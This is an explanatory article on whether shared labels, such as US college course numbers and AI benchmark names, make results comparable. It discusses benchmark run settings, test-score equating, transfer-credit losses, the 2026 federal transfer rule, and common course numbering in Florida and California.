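# Course Numbers and Benchmark Names: Does a Shared Label Make AI Results Comparable?

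## Course numbers, benchmark names and what makes two results comparable

Most colleges in the United States identify a course by a subject and a number, such as Statistics 101, and similar courses at different colleges often have similar numbers. Companies that build AI models also publish test results under shared names, each referring to a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a way of scoring answers. People in both fields use these shared labels to compare results from different places, but the labels omit much about how each result was produced.

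Suppose a student passes Statistics 101 at one college, transfers to another that also teaches a Statistics 101, and asks for credit. A staff member at the second college reads the first college's course outline, which lists the course's topics, hours, prerequisites and learning outcomes. The outline doesn't include regression, so the staff member refuses and the student takes Statistics 101 again.

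OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a new model in September 2026, includes a table of benchmark results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of programming tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% and Claude Fable 5.1, from the rival company Anthropic, scored 55.8%. GPT-6 Astra may be better at this kind of work by that 2.1-point margin, but the table does not settle whether the two models ran under the same conditions. The Terminal-Bench row has no footnote, and the footnotes to other rows describe several differences in testing. OpenAI lifted a six-hour time limit for its own models on one benchmark (it adds that this had little impact), gave its own model an extra instruction about coding style on another, and on a third used Claude scores that reflect three modifications to the test.

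### The basic terms

A course number usually combines a subject abbreviation with three or four digits, the first of which roughly indicates the level. Each college is generally free to choose its own numbers. Colleges count finished coursework toward a degree in credits, so the student above lost credits as well as time. Articulation is a formal decision that a course at one college counts as a given course at another, and colleges generally reach it by comparing the stated contents of the two. Some states go further with common course numbering, which gives courses that reviewers judge comparable the same number at every participating college.

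*Terminal-Bench*, a reference page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, defines a score on the benchmark as the percentage of tasks solved, generally averaged over several passes through the whole set. The harness is the code that gives a model the tasks and grades its answers. The scorer, which does the grading, can be a fixed rule, a program or a second AI model. For tasks that take many steps, evaluators also wrap the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, instructions and repeated turns so it can act as an agent. Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench results for each pair of model and scaffold because the scaffold can change the result.

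A benchmark's maintainer is the organisation that publishes it and may verify official results. Many published scores are self-reported, meaning that the model's developer ran the test and published the score. Nominal equivalence means treating two things as the same because they share a name or number.

### A score depends on more than the model

A reported score is the output of a function with at least eight inputs:

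score = f(model, tasks, prompt, sampling, scaffold, environment, scorer, serving)

Everything after the model can vary while the benchmark's name stays the same. These inputs are the run settings.

- Tasks: between versions 3.0 and 4.0 the Terminal-Bench set went from 74 tasks to 66, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page from a data company, counts 20 more that the maintainers revised.
- Prompt: this is the text that puts the task to the model. OpenAI's extra instruction on coding style asked for "clean, mergeable code" and no needless test files.
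- Sampling: these settings govern how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. The best known is temperature, and Epoch AI found defaults between 0 and 1 in popular code libraries that run the same science test.
- Scaffold: Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI give a model different tools and different instructions.
- Environment: an agent works on some machine, with so much memory and so much time. On a test of building software exploits, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.
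- Scorer: OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5.4, grade the Claude models' answers on a health benchmark. Epoch AI notes that the choice of a grading model can have a sizable effect.
- Serving: evaluators reach a model through some company's servers and software. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one that most services offer.

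Now let one evaluator run model A under settings s, and another run model B under settings t. A reader who subtracts one score from the other gets the sum of two things:

f(A, s) − f(B, t) = [f(A, s) − f(B, s)] + [f(B, s) − f(B, t)]

The left bracket is the model gap, the difference between A and B under the same settings. The right bracket is the settings gap, the amount B would gain by moving from t to s. If the settings match, the settings gap is zero and the published difference equals the model gap. Otherwise, the reader needs a limit on the size of the settings gap. If it is at most L points in either direction, the model gap is within L points of the published difference, and A is certain to lead under the same settings only if L is smaller than that difference.

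Suppose the published difference is 2 points, about what the Terminal-Bench row shows. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* gives a measured figure for L. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the setups with the most and the least computing resources scored 6 points apart, more than chance would explain (p < 0.01). With L at 6, the model gap could be anything from −4 to +8 points, so A might well be the worse model. If L were 1, the gap would be between 1 and 3 points and A would still be ahead.

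Six points is probably too large a margin to apply to the row in OpenAI's table, because the figure comes from an older version of the benchmark and from the two ends of a range. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processors and memory for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then picked a reasonable setting that left the final scores unaffected. This fixes much of the problem for anyone who keeps to the official resources, but it doesn't address differences in prompts, scaffolds or serving. With 66 tasks, each is worth about 1.5 points, so the lead is less than a task and a half.

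A reversal of this kind did occur on an earlier version of the benchmark. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), a chart from June, shows figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 beats Claude Mythos 5 by 88.0 to 84.3. On the harness that Anthropic used, Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0 and GPT-5.5 scores between 81 and 83.

Even when two models are tested with the same settings, the gap between their scores depends on which settings are used. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds make an especially large difference to weaker models, so a good scaffold may narrow the gap seen with a minimal one. Two evaluators can each test both models with the same settings, but choose different settings from each other, and report different gaps without either making a mistake.

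### Same label, same content, same meaning

People read three claims into a shared name. The first is that the labels match, which anyone can see. The second is that the contents match, so that both Statistics 101 courses cover the same topics, or both models faced the same tasks. The third and strongest is that the results mean the same thing, so that a B from one college shows as much knowledge of statistics as a B from the other, and 57.9% under one company's settings shows as much ability as 57.9% under another's. Nominal equivalence is inferring the third claim from the first alone.

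Two results may not be comparable even when the test content is the same. Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may then answer in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that includes the substitute's answers and one that counts every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis, another tester, found that the substitute took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, and it published a single blended score. All of these scores are labeled "Claude Fable 5". Those that include the substitute's answers are useful to a customer who wants to know what the product delivers, but not to someone who wants to know what Fable 5 itself can do.

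Scores can also have the same meaning when the test questions differ. The SAT, a US college admissions test, uses a different set of questions, called a form, at each major sitting. Admissions officers can still rely on a 600 meaning much the same whichever form a student took, according to the National Research Council's *Executive Summary* to *Uncommon Measures*, a 1999 report on linking school tests. Making scores comparable in this way takes deliberate work, and specialists in educational measurement have studied how to do it for about a century.

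### When test scores are interchangeable

The work consists of building the forms to one specification and then equating them, that is, adjusting the scores for whatever unintended differences in difficulty remain. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the simplest version, which matches the averages (μ) and standard deviations (σ) of the two forms. A score x on form X becomes this score on form Y:

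y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

A score one standard deviation above average on form X is converted to the score one standard deviation above average on form Y. If the equating succeeds, the scores are interchangeable, and anyone may use the converted score for any purpose as if it came from form Y. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, warn that an error in the conversion can affect the scores of everyone who took the test.

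The formula will run on any two columns of numbers, including ones that have nothing to do with each other. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, therefore discussed five requirements that a pair of tests and the conversion between them should meet:

1. Same construct: both tests measure the same ability.
2. Equal reliability: both tests measure it with the same precision.
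3. Symmetry: the conversion from X to Y is the exact inverse of the conversion from Y to X.
4. Equity: a test taker has no reason to prefer one test to the other.
5. Population invariance: the conversion comes out the same whichever group of test takers the analysts use to compute it.

Symmetry rules out the most obvious way to link two tests, which is to predict one score from the other. Suppose tests X and Y both have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The best prediction for someone who scores 70 on X is 66 on Y, because predictions shrink toward the average. Predicting back from 66 on Y gives 62.8 on X, not the original 70. Equating matches 70 on X with 70 on Y in both directions.

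Analysts can put a number on population invariance. The measure that von Davier and Liu (2006), in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, and their contributors applied to five testing programmes starts with a separate conversion for each subgroup, men and women for instance. It then compares these with the conversion e_P for everyone:

RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_j [e_j(x) − e_P(x)]² ) / σ_Y

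Here e_j is the conversion for subgroup j and w_j is that subgroup's weight. A value of zero means the subgroups have the same conversion at score x.

If models are treated as test takers and developers as subgroups, the June 2026 figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1 would do badly here. Anthropic's figures are higher than OpenAI's by 3.7 points for Claude Mythos 5 and 3.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, but lower by 5 to 7 points for GPT-5.5. Unless chance produced the reversal, no conversion that preserves the order of scores can fit both companies' models. The figures also fail the equity requirement, because OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer one harness.

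Moses's more recent list also requires equal conditions of measurement, the requirement that most closely matches run settings. It covers the instructions, layout, timing, scoring procedures and aids, and whether candidates work on paper or on a computer. Giving one model better tools than another would break this requirement, just as letting only one candidate use a calculator would.

Real tests never meet all these requirements perfectly, and Moses calls them aspirational. The psychometrician Frederic Lord complained in 1980 that equating is either unnecessary or impossible, because strictly parallel forms do not need it and other forms cannot be fully equated. Testing programmes equate anyway, because otherwise candidates who drew the harder form would be at a disadvantage. They can do so because they control both forms, but nobody has that control over two AI companies.

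### *Uncommon Measures* and the single scale

The US Congress once asked whether statistics could make test results comparable without such control. In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests, and some opponents replied that the country could link the tests it already had. Congress asked the National Research Council whether commercial and state tests could be put on one scale with each other and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what pupils know. Linkage here means any established statistical method for connecting scores on different tests and reporting them on a common scale, as defined in the council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999).

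The committee focused on fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics tests. It concluded that it was not feasible to put the full array of tests on a single scale, or to report each pupil's score from all those tests on the NAEP scale. Reducing the number of tests did not help much unless the remaining ones were already very similar. Two tests might be linked under limited conditions, but the inferences a reader could draw would depend on the tests' content, format, margins of error and uses, and on the stakes for those who took them.

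The National Research Council compared linking test scores to converting temperatures. One formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and equating two forms of the SAT is not very different, but most pairs of school tests can't be linked so simply. One could compute a formula linking a reading test to a mathematics test, but the result would be ambiguous because mathematics performance can't be interpreted in terms of reading skills. The committee added that a link may be appropriate for one purpose and unacceptable for another.

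AI researchers have since built a single scale of their own. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. σ, which earlier stood for a standard deviation, is here an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues note that scores from outside sources generally come from different scaffolds for different models, but the formula has no term for run settings, so any effect of the scaffold ends up in the model's estimated capability or in the error.

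How much differences in settings matter depends on how the results are used. Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the long-run trend, and they found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. A few points of noise from settings will barely affect that trend over several years. But the top ten models in late 2025 were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so the same noise could change their order.

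## US course numbers and how colleges decide that two courses match

Until about 1870, American colleges had little use for course numbers because their curriculum was a set of mandatory courses. Charles W. Eliot, president of Harvard, introduced electives and redesigned the university's catalogue in 1870–71. Other universities followed, and as research became more specialised, they divided their catalogues into numbered courses by department. *101 101*, Daniel Engber's 2006 Slate article on how introductory courses got their number, dates the switch to three-digit numbers to around the late 1920s.

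In 1935, two researchers at Kent State published a paper praising the change, which they thought was replacing a "loose hodgepodge" with a logical arrangement. Each digit of a Kent State number had its own job:

- The first digit gave the college year, so freshman courses began with 1.
- The second digit gave the content area, or showed whether students could take the course for credit.
- The third digit gave the course's place in a sequence, counting from 0.

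An introductory English course at Kent State might therefore be numbered 160, with the 1 for first year, the 6 for its content area and the 0 for the first course in its sequence. The equivalent course at the University of Buffalo might be 101. At Kent State, 101 would have meant the second course in a first-year sequence, probably in a different area, so a student who matched the two catalogues by number could easily have picked the wrong course.

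Buffalo usually gets the credit for inventing "101", but the evidence is thin. Engber relied on the *Oxford English Dictionary*, whose earliest example came from a 1929 Buffalo catalogue. In UB Reporter's *UB originates '101' course numbering* (2009), John Edens of the university's archives says that when a researcher asked the staff to confirm this, they found the number in a 1924 Buffalo catalogue that also explained the numbering scheme for the first time. The dictionary's editors agreed to correct the entry when they next revised it. The archivists then began to doubt that the number originated at Buffalo. They found no record of anyone there devising the scheme or copying it from another college. Although the article's headline says that Buffalo originated the numbering, Edens only suggested assuming so until someone proves otherwise.

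Engber's account only partly supports the common explanation that course numbers were meant to make transfer between colleges easier. Each college made up its own scheme, and the Kent State researchers were praising orderly catalogues, which a college can achieve without agreeing with any other college. Colleges that adopted numbers later did have a reason to copy their neighbours. In the 1920s students began to think of college as a way to get a job, so they needed credentials that could be compared with those from elsewhere, and introductory courses were easier to compare if they had the same number. This would explain why 101 became so common even though nobody had checked that the courses covered the same material. Engber's article is short and quotes only one paper from the period, so it doesn't rule out that some college had transfer in mind.

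### From a transcript to a decision

Students who want to transfer credits generally have to send the new college a transcript. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Students Need More Information to Help Reduce Challenges in Transferring College Credits* (2017) that the new college generally has discretion over which credits to accept. The college's criteria can include a minimum grade, the quality of the student's work, how the course compares in level and content with similar courses at the new college, and whether it applies to the student's degree.

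Staff can settle many cases without reading a course outline. They may start by checking the other college's accreditation, which is approval from an outside agency, usually a private nonprofit, that sets and enforces quality standards. Some accreditors have traditionally worked in one region of the country and others nationwide. In 2005, GAO found that regionally accredited colleges usually preferred to accept credits only from other regionally accredited colleges. Several organisations and colleges that GAO interviewed for its 2017 report said that people in higher education see national accreditation as less stringent, though the U.S. Department of Education holds both types of accreditor to the same requirements.

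A college that refuses a course on this ground is judging it by a label, just as it would by accepting every course called 101. The practice evidently continues, because the U.S. Department of Education was still concerned about it in February 2026, when it published *Clarification of the Appropriate Use of Terms "National" and "Regional"*, a proposed interpretation of how accreditors may use the two words.

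Staff can also look for an existing articulation agreement, which specifies how courses at one college meet the requirements of another, and apply it instead of making a new decision. GAO estimated that 68% of colleges in the federal student aid programmes listed such agreements on their websites, and some states have agreements that cover their public colleges. Of the 25 colleges and higher education organisations GAO interviewed, 16 said that credits are harder to transfer when neither an agreement nor a state policy applies.

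If there is no agreement, someone has to compare the courses. Suppose the outlines of the two Statistics 101 courses from the start of this reference contain the following.

| | First college | Second college |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 45 class hours, 3 credits | 60 class hours, 4 credits |
| Level | First year | First year |
| Prerequisites | School algebra | School algebra |
| Topics | Summarising data, probability, confidence intervals, significance tests | The same topics, plus regression |
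| Learning outcomes | Test whether two averages differ | The same, and fit a line to data and interpret it |

The level and prerequisites match, but the hours differ by a quarter. The second college probably spends its extra 15 hours on regression, the one topic the first college leaves out. Whether this matters depends on what the student will do next. An economics student may go straight into a course that begins with regression, and would be unprepared for it. A history student who needs only one quantitative reasoning course would lose very little. A careful reviewer could therefore refuse the economics student and accept the history student based on the same two outlines. The National Research Council made a similar point about linked test scores.

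### Credit accepted and credit that counts

Colleges can also accept a course without counting it toward the requirements of the student's major. One GAO interviewee gave the example of a biology course that a college accepts as a general science elective but not toward the science requirement for a biology degree. The student keeps the credits but still has to take another biology course. Interviewees at 12 of the 25 colleges and organisations raised this problem, and some thought it more important than whether credits transfer at all.

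Even students who plan ahead can find after transferring that some of their courses don't count toward their degree. GAO heard about a community college student who met an adviser to choose the courses she would need for a four-year business degree. After she transferred, an adviser at the new college told her that much of her coursework would not apply because her business classes were not in an applicable field. Students can ask the new college first, since it generally has the final say, but some colleges do not complete an official evaluation until after the enrolment deadline.

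### The 43% estimate

GAO estimated that students who transferred lost 43% of their credits on average, or about 13 credits. That is roughly four courses, or nearly a semester of full-time study. The estimate comes from a federal study that followed students who first enrolled in the 2003–04 academic year and collected their transcripts over six years. About 35% of them transferred at least once. GAO looked only at each student's first transfer and counted a move as a transfer if it lasted more than four months. It counted a credit as lost if the student had earned it at the old college and the new college did not accept it.

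The average hides very large differences between types of transfer. Some of the groups below overlap.

| Type of transfer | Share of transfer students | Average share of credits lost |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers | 100% | 43% |
| Public college to public college | 62% | 37% |
| Two-year public to four-year public | 26% | 22% |
| Two-year public to two-year public | 13% | 69% |
| Private for-profit to public | 4% | 94% |
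| Two-year public to two-year for-profit | about 1% | 95% |

GAO did not analyse why colleges turned credits down, so the 43% can't be read as the share of courses that failed a comparison of contents. The estimate also includes credits that no college considered, because GAO did not adjust for students who didn't tell the new college about their earlier study. GAO cites a finding by the National Center for Education Statistics, the Department's statistical agency, that students with a grade average one point higher transferred 22% more credits. Grade average predicted credit loss as well as the direction of transfer did.

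Students who transfer between two-year public colleges lose about three times as large a share of their credits as students who transfer from a two-year to a four-year public college. Course content does not easily explain this gap, because both groups bring credits from the same type of college. It also seems unlikely that community colleges judge one another's courses much more strictly than universities do. More of the students who transfer between community colleges may never submit a transcript, or may switch to a vocational programme where their old credits don't count. They may also have taken different courses. GAO's data don't distinguish between these explanations.

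The estimate overstates how often colleges reject a course for its content, but it also misses courses that transfer and don't help the student graduate. If a college accepts a biology course as an elective and then makes the student take another one for the major, this doesn't count as a loss under GAO's definition.

The 43% figure is also old, because it describes people who started college more than twenty years ago. GAO had interim data on students who started in 2011–12, who transferred at a similar rate (17% within three years, against 20% for the earlier group), but it based its estimate of lost credits on the earlier group. The figure is still central to the current debate, and *Colleges Prepare for Credit Transfer Regulations* (Blake, 2026), a news report from November, uses it. Colleges may now accept more or less transfer credit than they did then.

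### What an outline leaves out

A course outline records what a college intends to teach. It may not show how far the instructor got, how hard the exam was or how much help students had with their assignments. Some course descriptions are only a few lines long, and a college may revise a course without updating its description. Students can learn quite different things from two courses with nearly identical outlines.

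Staff at the new college may suspect such a difference but be unable to check it. People at 12 of the 25 colleges and organisations GAO interviewed said that four-year colleges sometimes see credits from two-year colleges as less rigorous or more technical. Staff can find out whether a course is technical by comparing topics, but they learn little about its rigour that way.

A minimum grade does not solve this either. A new college that requires a C assumes that a C from the old college reflects about as much knowledge as one of its own. Comparing outlines can show that the contents match, but it does not test this assumption about grades.

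A college could test that assumption by following students into the next course. Suppose the second college has both its own students and transfer students in its regression course, all with a B in Statistics 101. If the transfer students average half a grade lower in regression, the two Bs probably did not mean the same thing. The college would have to allow for other differences between the groups, since transfer students are also adjusting to a new campus and may work longer hours. It would also need enough transfer students from the same college to tell a real gap from chance, which might take years for a rarely transferred course.

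Some colleges have tried to agree on what students should know instead of comparing courses one by one. Under the Interstate Passport, a programme of the Western Interstate Commission for Higher Education, faculty and other staff from several states agreed on learning outcomes for general education, the broad courses that students usually take in the first half of a degree, and on criteria for judging proficiency. A student who achieves the outcomes at one member college can transfer those general education credits to any other. This comes closer to comparing results, but it relies on each college to apply the criteria in the same way. The programme was small, with 21 member colleges in 2017.

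Colleges are now looking at AI to compare courses. Blake reports that interest in at least one AI platform for evaluating transfer credit has surged since the Department proposed new rules in 2026. Such software could help a registrar's office with thousands of courses to compare. But if it uses the same outlines as the staff, it will have the same trouble telling a rigorous course from an easy one.

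### The federal rule of October 2026

Since 2008, federal law has required colleges that take part in student aid programmes to publish their transfer criteria and list the colleges with which they have articulation agreements. A student could read all of this and still not know how a college would treat a particular course. The Department of Education addressed that gap in a wider overhaul of accreditation. It released the final rule on 29 October 2026, and the rule takes effect on 1 July 2027. Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, reports that the Department made "no substantive changes" to its August draft.

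That draft, the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The college publishes the date by which a student must submit a transcript in order to get a timely answer.
2. If the student meets that date, the college states in writing which credits it will award and which it won't. It also estimates how long replacing the refused credits would take and, where applicable, lists the courses needed.
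3. The college does this before the student signs an enrolment agreement, completes registration or makes a nonrefundable financial commitment, whichever comes first.
4. For each course that earns no credit, the college gives the student a written reason specific to that course.
5. The student can appeal within 15 calendar days of receiving the written notice.

The August text also treats two courses as matching if they are "comparable in content and learning outcomes." A college must award undergraduate credit for a course that a student completed successfully at another accredited college if it matches one of its own, unless the college gives a written basis for refusing in its academic standards or curricular requirements. It may not refuse because of which college taught the course or which accreditor approved that college, as long as the Department recognises the accreditor. This rules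 out the old preference for regional accreditation as a reason to refuse.

Accreditors will enforce much of this by checking a college's transfer policies when they accredit it or renew its accreditation. Colleges have a strong reason to comply because they need accreditation to take part in federal student aid, which provides more than $100 billion a year in grants and loans.

The procedure has some weaknesses. The deadline in step 3 applies to the list of accepted and refused credits, but the August text sets no such deadline for the written reasons in step 4. A student could therefore learn before paying a deposit that the college has refused credit for a course, but learn why only afterwards. The college also decides for itself whether two courses are comparable, and the text does not require anyone outside the college to hear the appeal.

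A college also seems able to comply without telling the biology student why the course doesn't count toward the major. If it accepts the course as an elective, it has awarded credit, so it owes no written reason. The EDU Ledger's *A Transfer-Credit Decision Should Come With an Explanation* (2026), an opinion article published four weeks after the final rule, argues that colleges should explain how coursework applies toward degree requirements before students make commitments they can't easily reverse. This would help with the problem that some of GAO's interviewees considered more serious.

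The U.S. Department of Education's first proposal was stronger. Its *Initial Draft Regulations for Discussion* (2026), which it took into negotiations in April, would have required colleges to presume that credits from any college with a nationally recognised accreditor counted toward general education or electives. A college that refused credits would have needed a detailed academic reason specific to the student's courses, and would have had to tell the student what repeating or replacing the credits would cost. Colleges would also have had to publish any tables of equivalent courses in a standard data format, making it much easier to compare colleges' decisions. The August text includes neither the cost statement nor the standard format.

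The April draft would have counted an unexamined course toward electives or general education unless the college found an academic reason not to, while the August text requires credit only once the course is comparable to one of the college's own. The April presumption would have been a kind of nominal equivalence, with accreditation as the shared label instead of a course number. It would probably have done little academic harm, because an exact match of topics usually matters least in electives and general education.

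Colleges preferred the later version. Negotiators from higher education and the Department agreed on a text on 21 May, according to the Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA, 2026). The *Washington Update* from NAICU, an association of private colleges, called the agreed package "a substantial improvement over the Department's original proposal". Blake describes the final transfer rules as a watered-down version of that proposal.

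There is a fair argument for leaving the decision with the new college, which awards the degree and has to teach the student in later courses. But the college also has a conflict of interest, because it collects tuition when a student repeats a course. The Department expects colleges to lose some tuition revenue from transfer students under the new rules, and it justified its April draft partly by citing the money that students and taxpayers spend on duplicate courses. Written reasons won't remove the conflict, but they will give students something specific to challenge. An AI company has a similar conflict when it tests its own model against a rival's.

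Some colleges are trying to settle more of these decisions in advance. The Commission on Colleges and Universities, one of the largest accreditors, is setting up a consortium whose members would share one set of course equivalencies for general education. The commission's president, Stephen Pruitt, had hoped for 50 colleges, and more than 230 of the commission's roughly 800 have expressed interest. When Blake's report appeared, a faculty panel had not yet decided whether members must accept all of one another's general education credits or could make exceptions, such as for introductory mathematics in an engineering degree.

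## Florida and California: statewide course numbers with and without a guarantee

Colleges would choose whether to join Pruitt's consortium and share course equivalencies. Florida, by contrast, requires all its public colleges to use one numbering system, and a student who passes a course at one is entitled to credit for the matching course at another. Since 1995, California has passed three laws requiring common course numbers. Its community colleges now share numbers for some courses, but the state's public universities have not promised to treat those courses alike.

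### A Florida number, part by part

*Florida's Statewide Course Numbering System*, a page from Florida State University's course bulletin, explains the numbers using freshman composition, which 84 public and private institutions offer. A college where students normally take the course in their first year numbers it ENC 1101.

| Part | In ENC 1101 | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | ENC | English composition |
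| First digit | 1 | The year in which students at that college normally take the course |
| Second digit | 1 | Freshman composition |
| Third digit | 0 | Freshman composition skills |
| Fourth digit | 1 | Freshman composition skills I |
| Lab code | None | C would mean a combined lecture and laboratory, L a laboratory alone |

Each college recommends the first digit for its own courses. Faculty committees, whose members the state appoints, assign the prefix and the last three digits. The prefix depends on what the course covers, not on which department teaches it.

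Two courses can be equivalent even if their first digits differ. A community college may teach freshman composition as ENC 1101 while a state university teaches the same course as ENC 2101, because its students normally take it a year later. The university must give a transfer student who passed ENC 1101 credit for ENC 2101 and can't make the student take it again. Each digit also had a meaning in Kent State's 1935 scheme, but only at Kent State.

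### The judgement comes before the number

Florida's guarantee comes from section 1007.24 of the Florida Statutes, *Statewide course numbering system* (2026). Committees with members from school districts, public colleges and participating private colleges judge whether a course is academically equivalent to courses elsewhere. If they find it equivalent, the receiving college "shall" award credit to any transfer student who completed it satisfactorily. That credit counts toward the college's requirements on the same basis as credit its own students earn.

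A Florida number therefore records a comparison that a committee has already made. In most of the country, courses are numbered first and compared later, if at all. A student who sees ENC 1101 in one Florida catalogue and ENC 2101 in another can rely on the match because the committee compared the courses before the numbers were assigned.

The committees also consider who teaches the course, which a course outline usually omits. Equivalence under section 1007.24 includes the teachers' credentials, and the state's Department of Education must ensure that these are comparable to what the receiving college's accreditor requires. So even in Florida, matching digits are not quite enough for equivalence. The law still guarantees only the credit, not that grades from two colleges mean the same thing.

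Florida also partly addresses the problem of credit that transfers only as an elective. A participating college must apply general education credit to its general education requirements first, and may treat it as elective credit only after that. This rule doesn't extend to every requirement of a major.

### Keeping the numbers accurate

Each college controls the title, credits and content of its own courses, so a course can become less like its equivalents after a committee has numbered it. The statute has two main safeguards. Faculty committees must review courses on a regular schedule, and can recommend new numbers or levels. The state must also purge courses that a college has not taught for five years, unless the college has reasonable cause for the gap and expects to offer the course again within the next five.

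The purge removes entries for courses that colleges no longer teach. It doesn't address gradual changes to a course that a college teaches every term, so catching those depends on the reviews. Under the statute, the State Board of Education decides when the reviews happen.

Private colleges can join if they meet accreditation and licensing conditions. Some pay fees to cover the cost of review, and the state has up to 360 days to decide on a course once it has the materials. A college outside the system is not allowed to document its courses or record transcripts as if it belonged. Otherwise it could list a course as ENC 1101 that no committee had reviewed, and students would reasonably assume that the credit would transfer. Some benchmark maintainers protect their benchmarks' names in a similar way.

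### Where the guarantee stops

Florida State University lists several kinds of course that the receiving college may refuse:

- Courses that the receiving college does not offer.
- Courses that a student took at a college without regional accreditation before the date on which the course became transferable.
- Courses whose last three digits fall between 900 and 999, such as special topics, theses and study abroad.
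- Internships, apprenticeships, clinical placements and study abroad courses with other numbers.
- Graduate courses, and applied academics for adult education.
- Applied courses in art, dance, interior design, music and theatre, and police academy-style skills courses in criminal justice.

Florida tells colleges to evaluate special topics courses in the 900 series one by one, because two of them could have the same number and cover entirely different subjects. These courses need not transfer even when their numbers match, although the state requires some courses with different numbers to transfer as the same course.

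For the applied arts courses, the new college may ask for a portfolio or an audition. A committee can compare what two piano courses cover, but that shows little about how well a particular student plays. The college can learn this by listening to the student, which is much closer to comparing results than reading two course outlines.

A course guaranteed to transfer may still earn fewer credits than the student expects, because some colleges use quarters and others use semesters. For example, 4 quarter hours often become 2.67 semester hours.

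### California's attempts from 1995 to 2021

California's first law on common course numbering, in 1995, required the community colleges' governing board to develop a system for every district and the chancellor's office to absorb the cost within its existing budget. A second law, in 2004, required common numbers for the 20 majors in highest demand by June 2006, at both the community colleges and the California State University (CSU). The University of California (UC), which runs the state's research universities, could choose whether to take part. This history comes from *AB 2236* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's analysis of a later bill.

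The 2004 law led to the Course Identification Numbering System, or C-ID. Faculty from the community colleges and CSU write a descriptor for a type of course, and a community college submits a course for review against it. If the course aligns with the descriptor, it receives a C-ID designation, which marks it as comparable to other courses with the same designation. C-ID has 496 active descriptors and nearly 30,000 approved courses.

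C-ID reviewers, like Florida's committees, look at a course before giving it a shared label. But Assemblymember Marc Berman thought students also needed to see the shared number in the catalogue, because someone taking classes at two community colleges could still find comparable courses under different numbers. His bill, AB 1111, became law in 2021 and required the community colleges to adopt common numbers that students would see by July 2024. A later law moved the deadline to July 2027.

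The new system uses templates, which set out the parts of a course outline that must be identical at every community college offering the course. Each college can add to the template. ICAS (2026), a committee of the three public systems' faculty senates, explains in its April 2026 minutes that many types of course can align with one C-ID descriptor, while each template belongs to a single common course.

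### Six common courses and 115 outlines

The first six common courses drew more than 550,000 enrolments in their first term, fall 2025. But AB 1111 only regulated what the community colleges called their courses, and didn't require CSU or UC to accept them.

All 115 community colleges therefore still must submit their own outlines to obtain transfer and articulation agreements, even for courses built on the same template. In its *October 2025 through December 2025 CCN Update*, the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office warns that those agreements are "not guaranteed". UC reviews courses centrally, while CSU relies on decisions by individual campuses, so decisions can easily differ.

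A CSU survey found that most of its campuses accepted the first six templates, according to the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Common Course Numbering (CCN) Council Updates* (2026), but some also consulted C-ID or the individual outlines. Universities that refused one of the first six courses usually did so for technical reasons, not because of content. The second batch had more serious problems. Some history courses were denied approval for a general education area and for one of CSU's American Institutions requirements, and the ICAS minutes describe such decisions as seemingly inconsistent with past approvals.

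Giving a course a common number can put its existing approvals at risk, because the college has to submit the revised outline for a new review. A history course, for example, could lose a transfer benefit it had under its old local number. ICAS members also found it hard to tell whether a refusal was due to the shared template or to what one college had written in its own outline, which would make the problem harder to fix.

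### Why California withheld the third phase

Faculty had drafted about 50 more templates for a third phase, which colleges were to offer from fall 2027. In March 2026 the chancellor's office decided not to release them until it has clear assurances from the universities. James Todd, the office's vice chancellor of academic affairs, wrote in *Common Course Numbering (CCN) Implementation Phase III Update* (2026) that without a binding agreement on templates, "Identical CCN course numbers may yield different transfer outcomes." He added that colleges and universities would also go on duplicating each other's reviews.

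This was probably the right decision. When two colleges use the same course number and the state promotes it as an aid to transfer, students have less reason to ask whether the courses match than if the numbers differed. The community colleges' statewide faculty senate had seen this danger earlier, and in fall 2024 it passed a resolution called "No Implementation without Articulation".

The three faculty senates made some progress in May, when they agreed in a joint memo that a template could replace each college's outline if it had enough detail (ICAS, 2026). One approval could then cover a course at all 115 colleges. If reviewers found a template too vague, they would send it back with comments, and universities would keep using each college's outline until they approved a revised template.

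The memo covers decisions about whether the university accepts the credits at all and whether they count toward general education. It leaves for later whether a course matches a particular university course or prepares students for a major.

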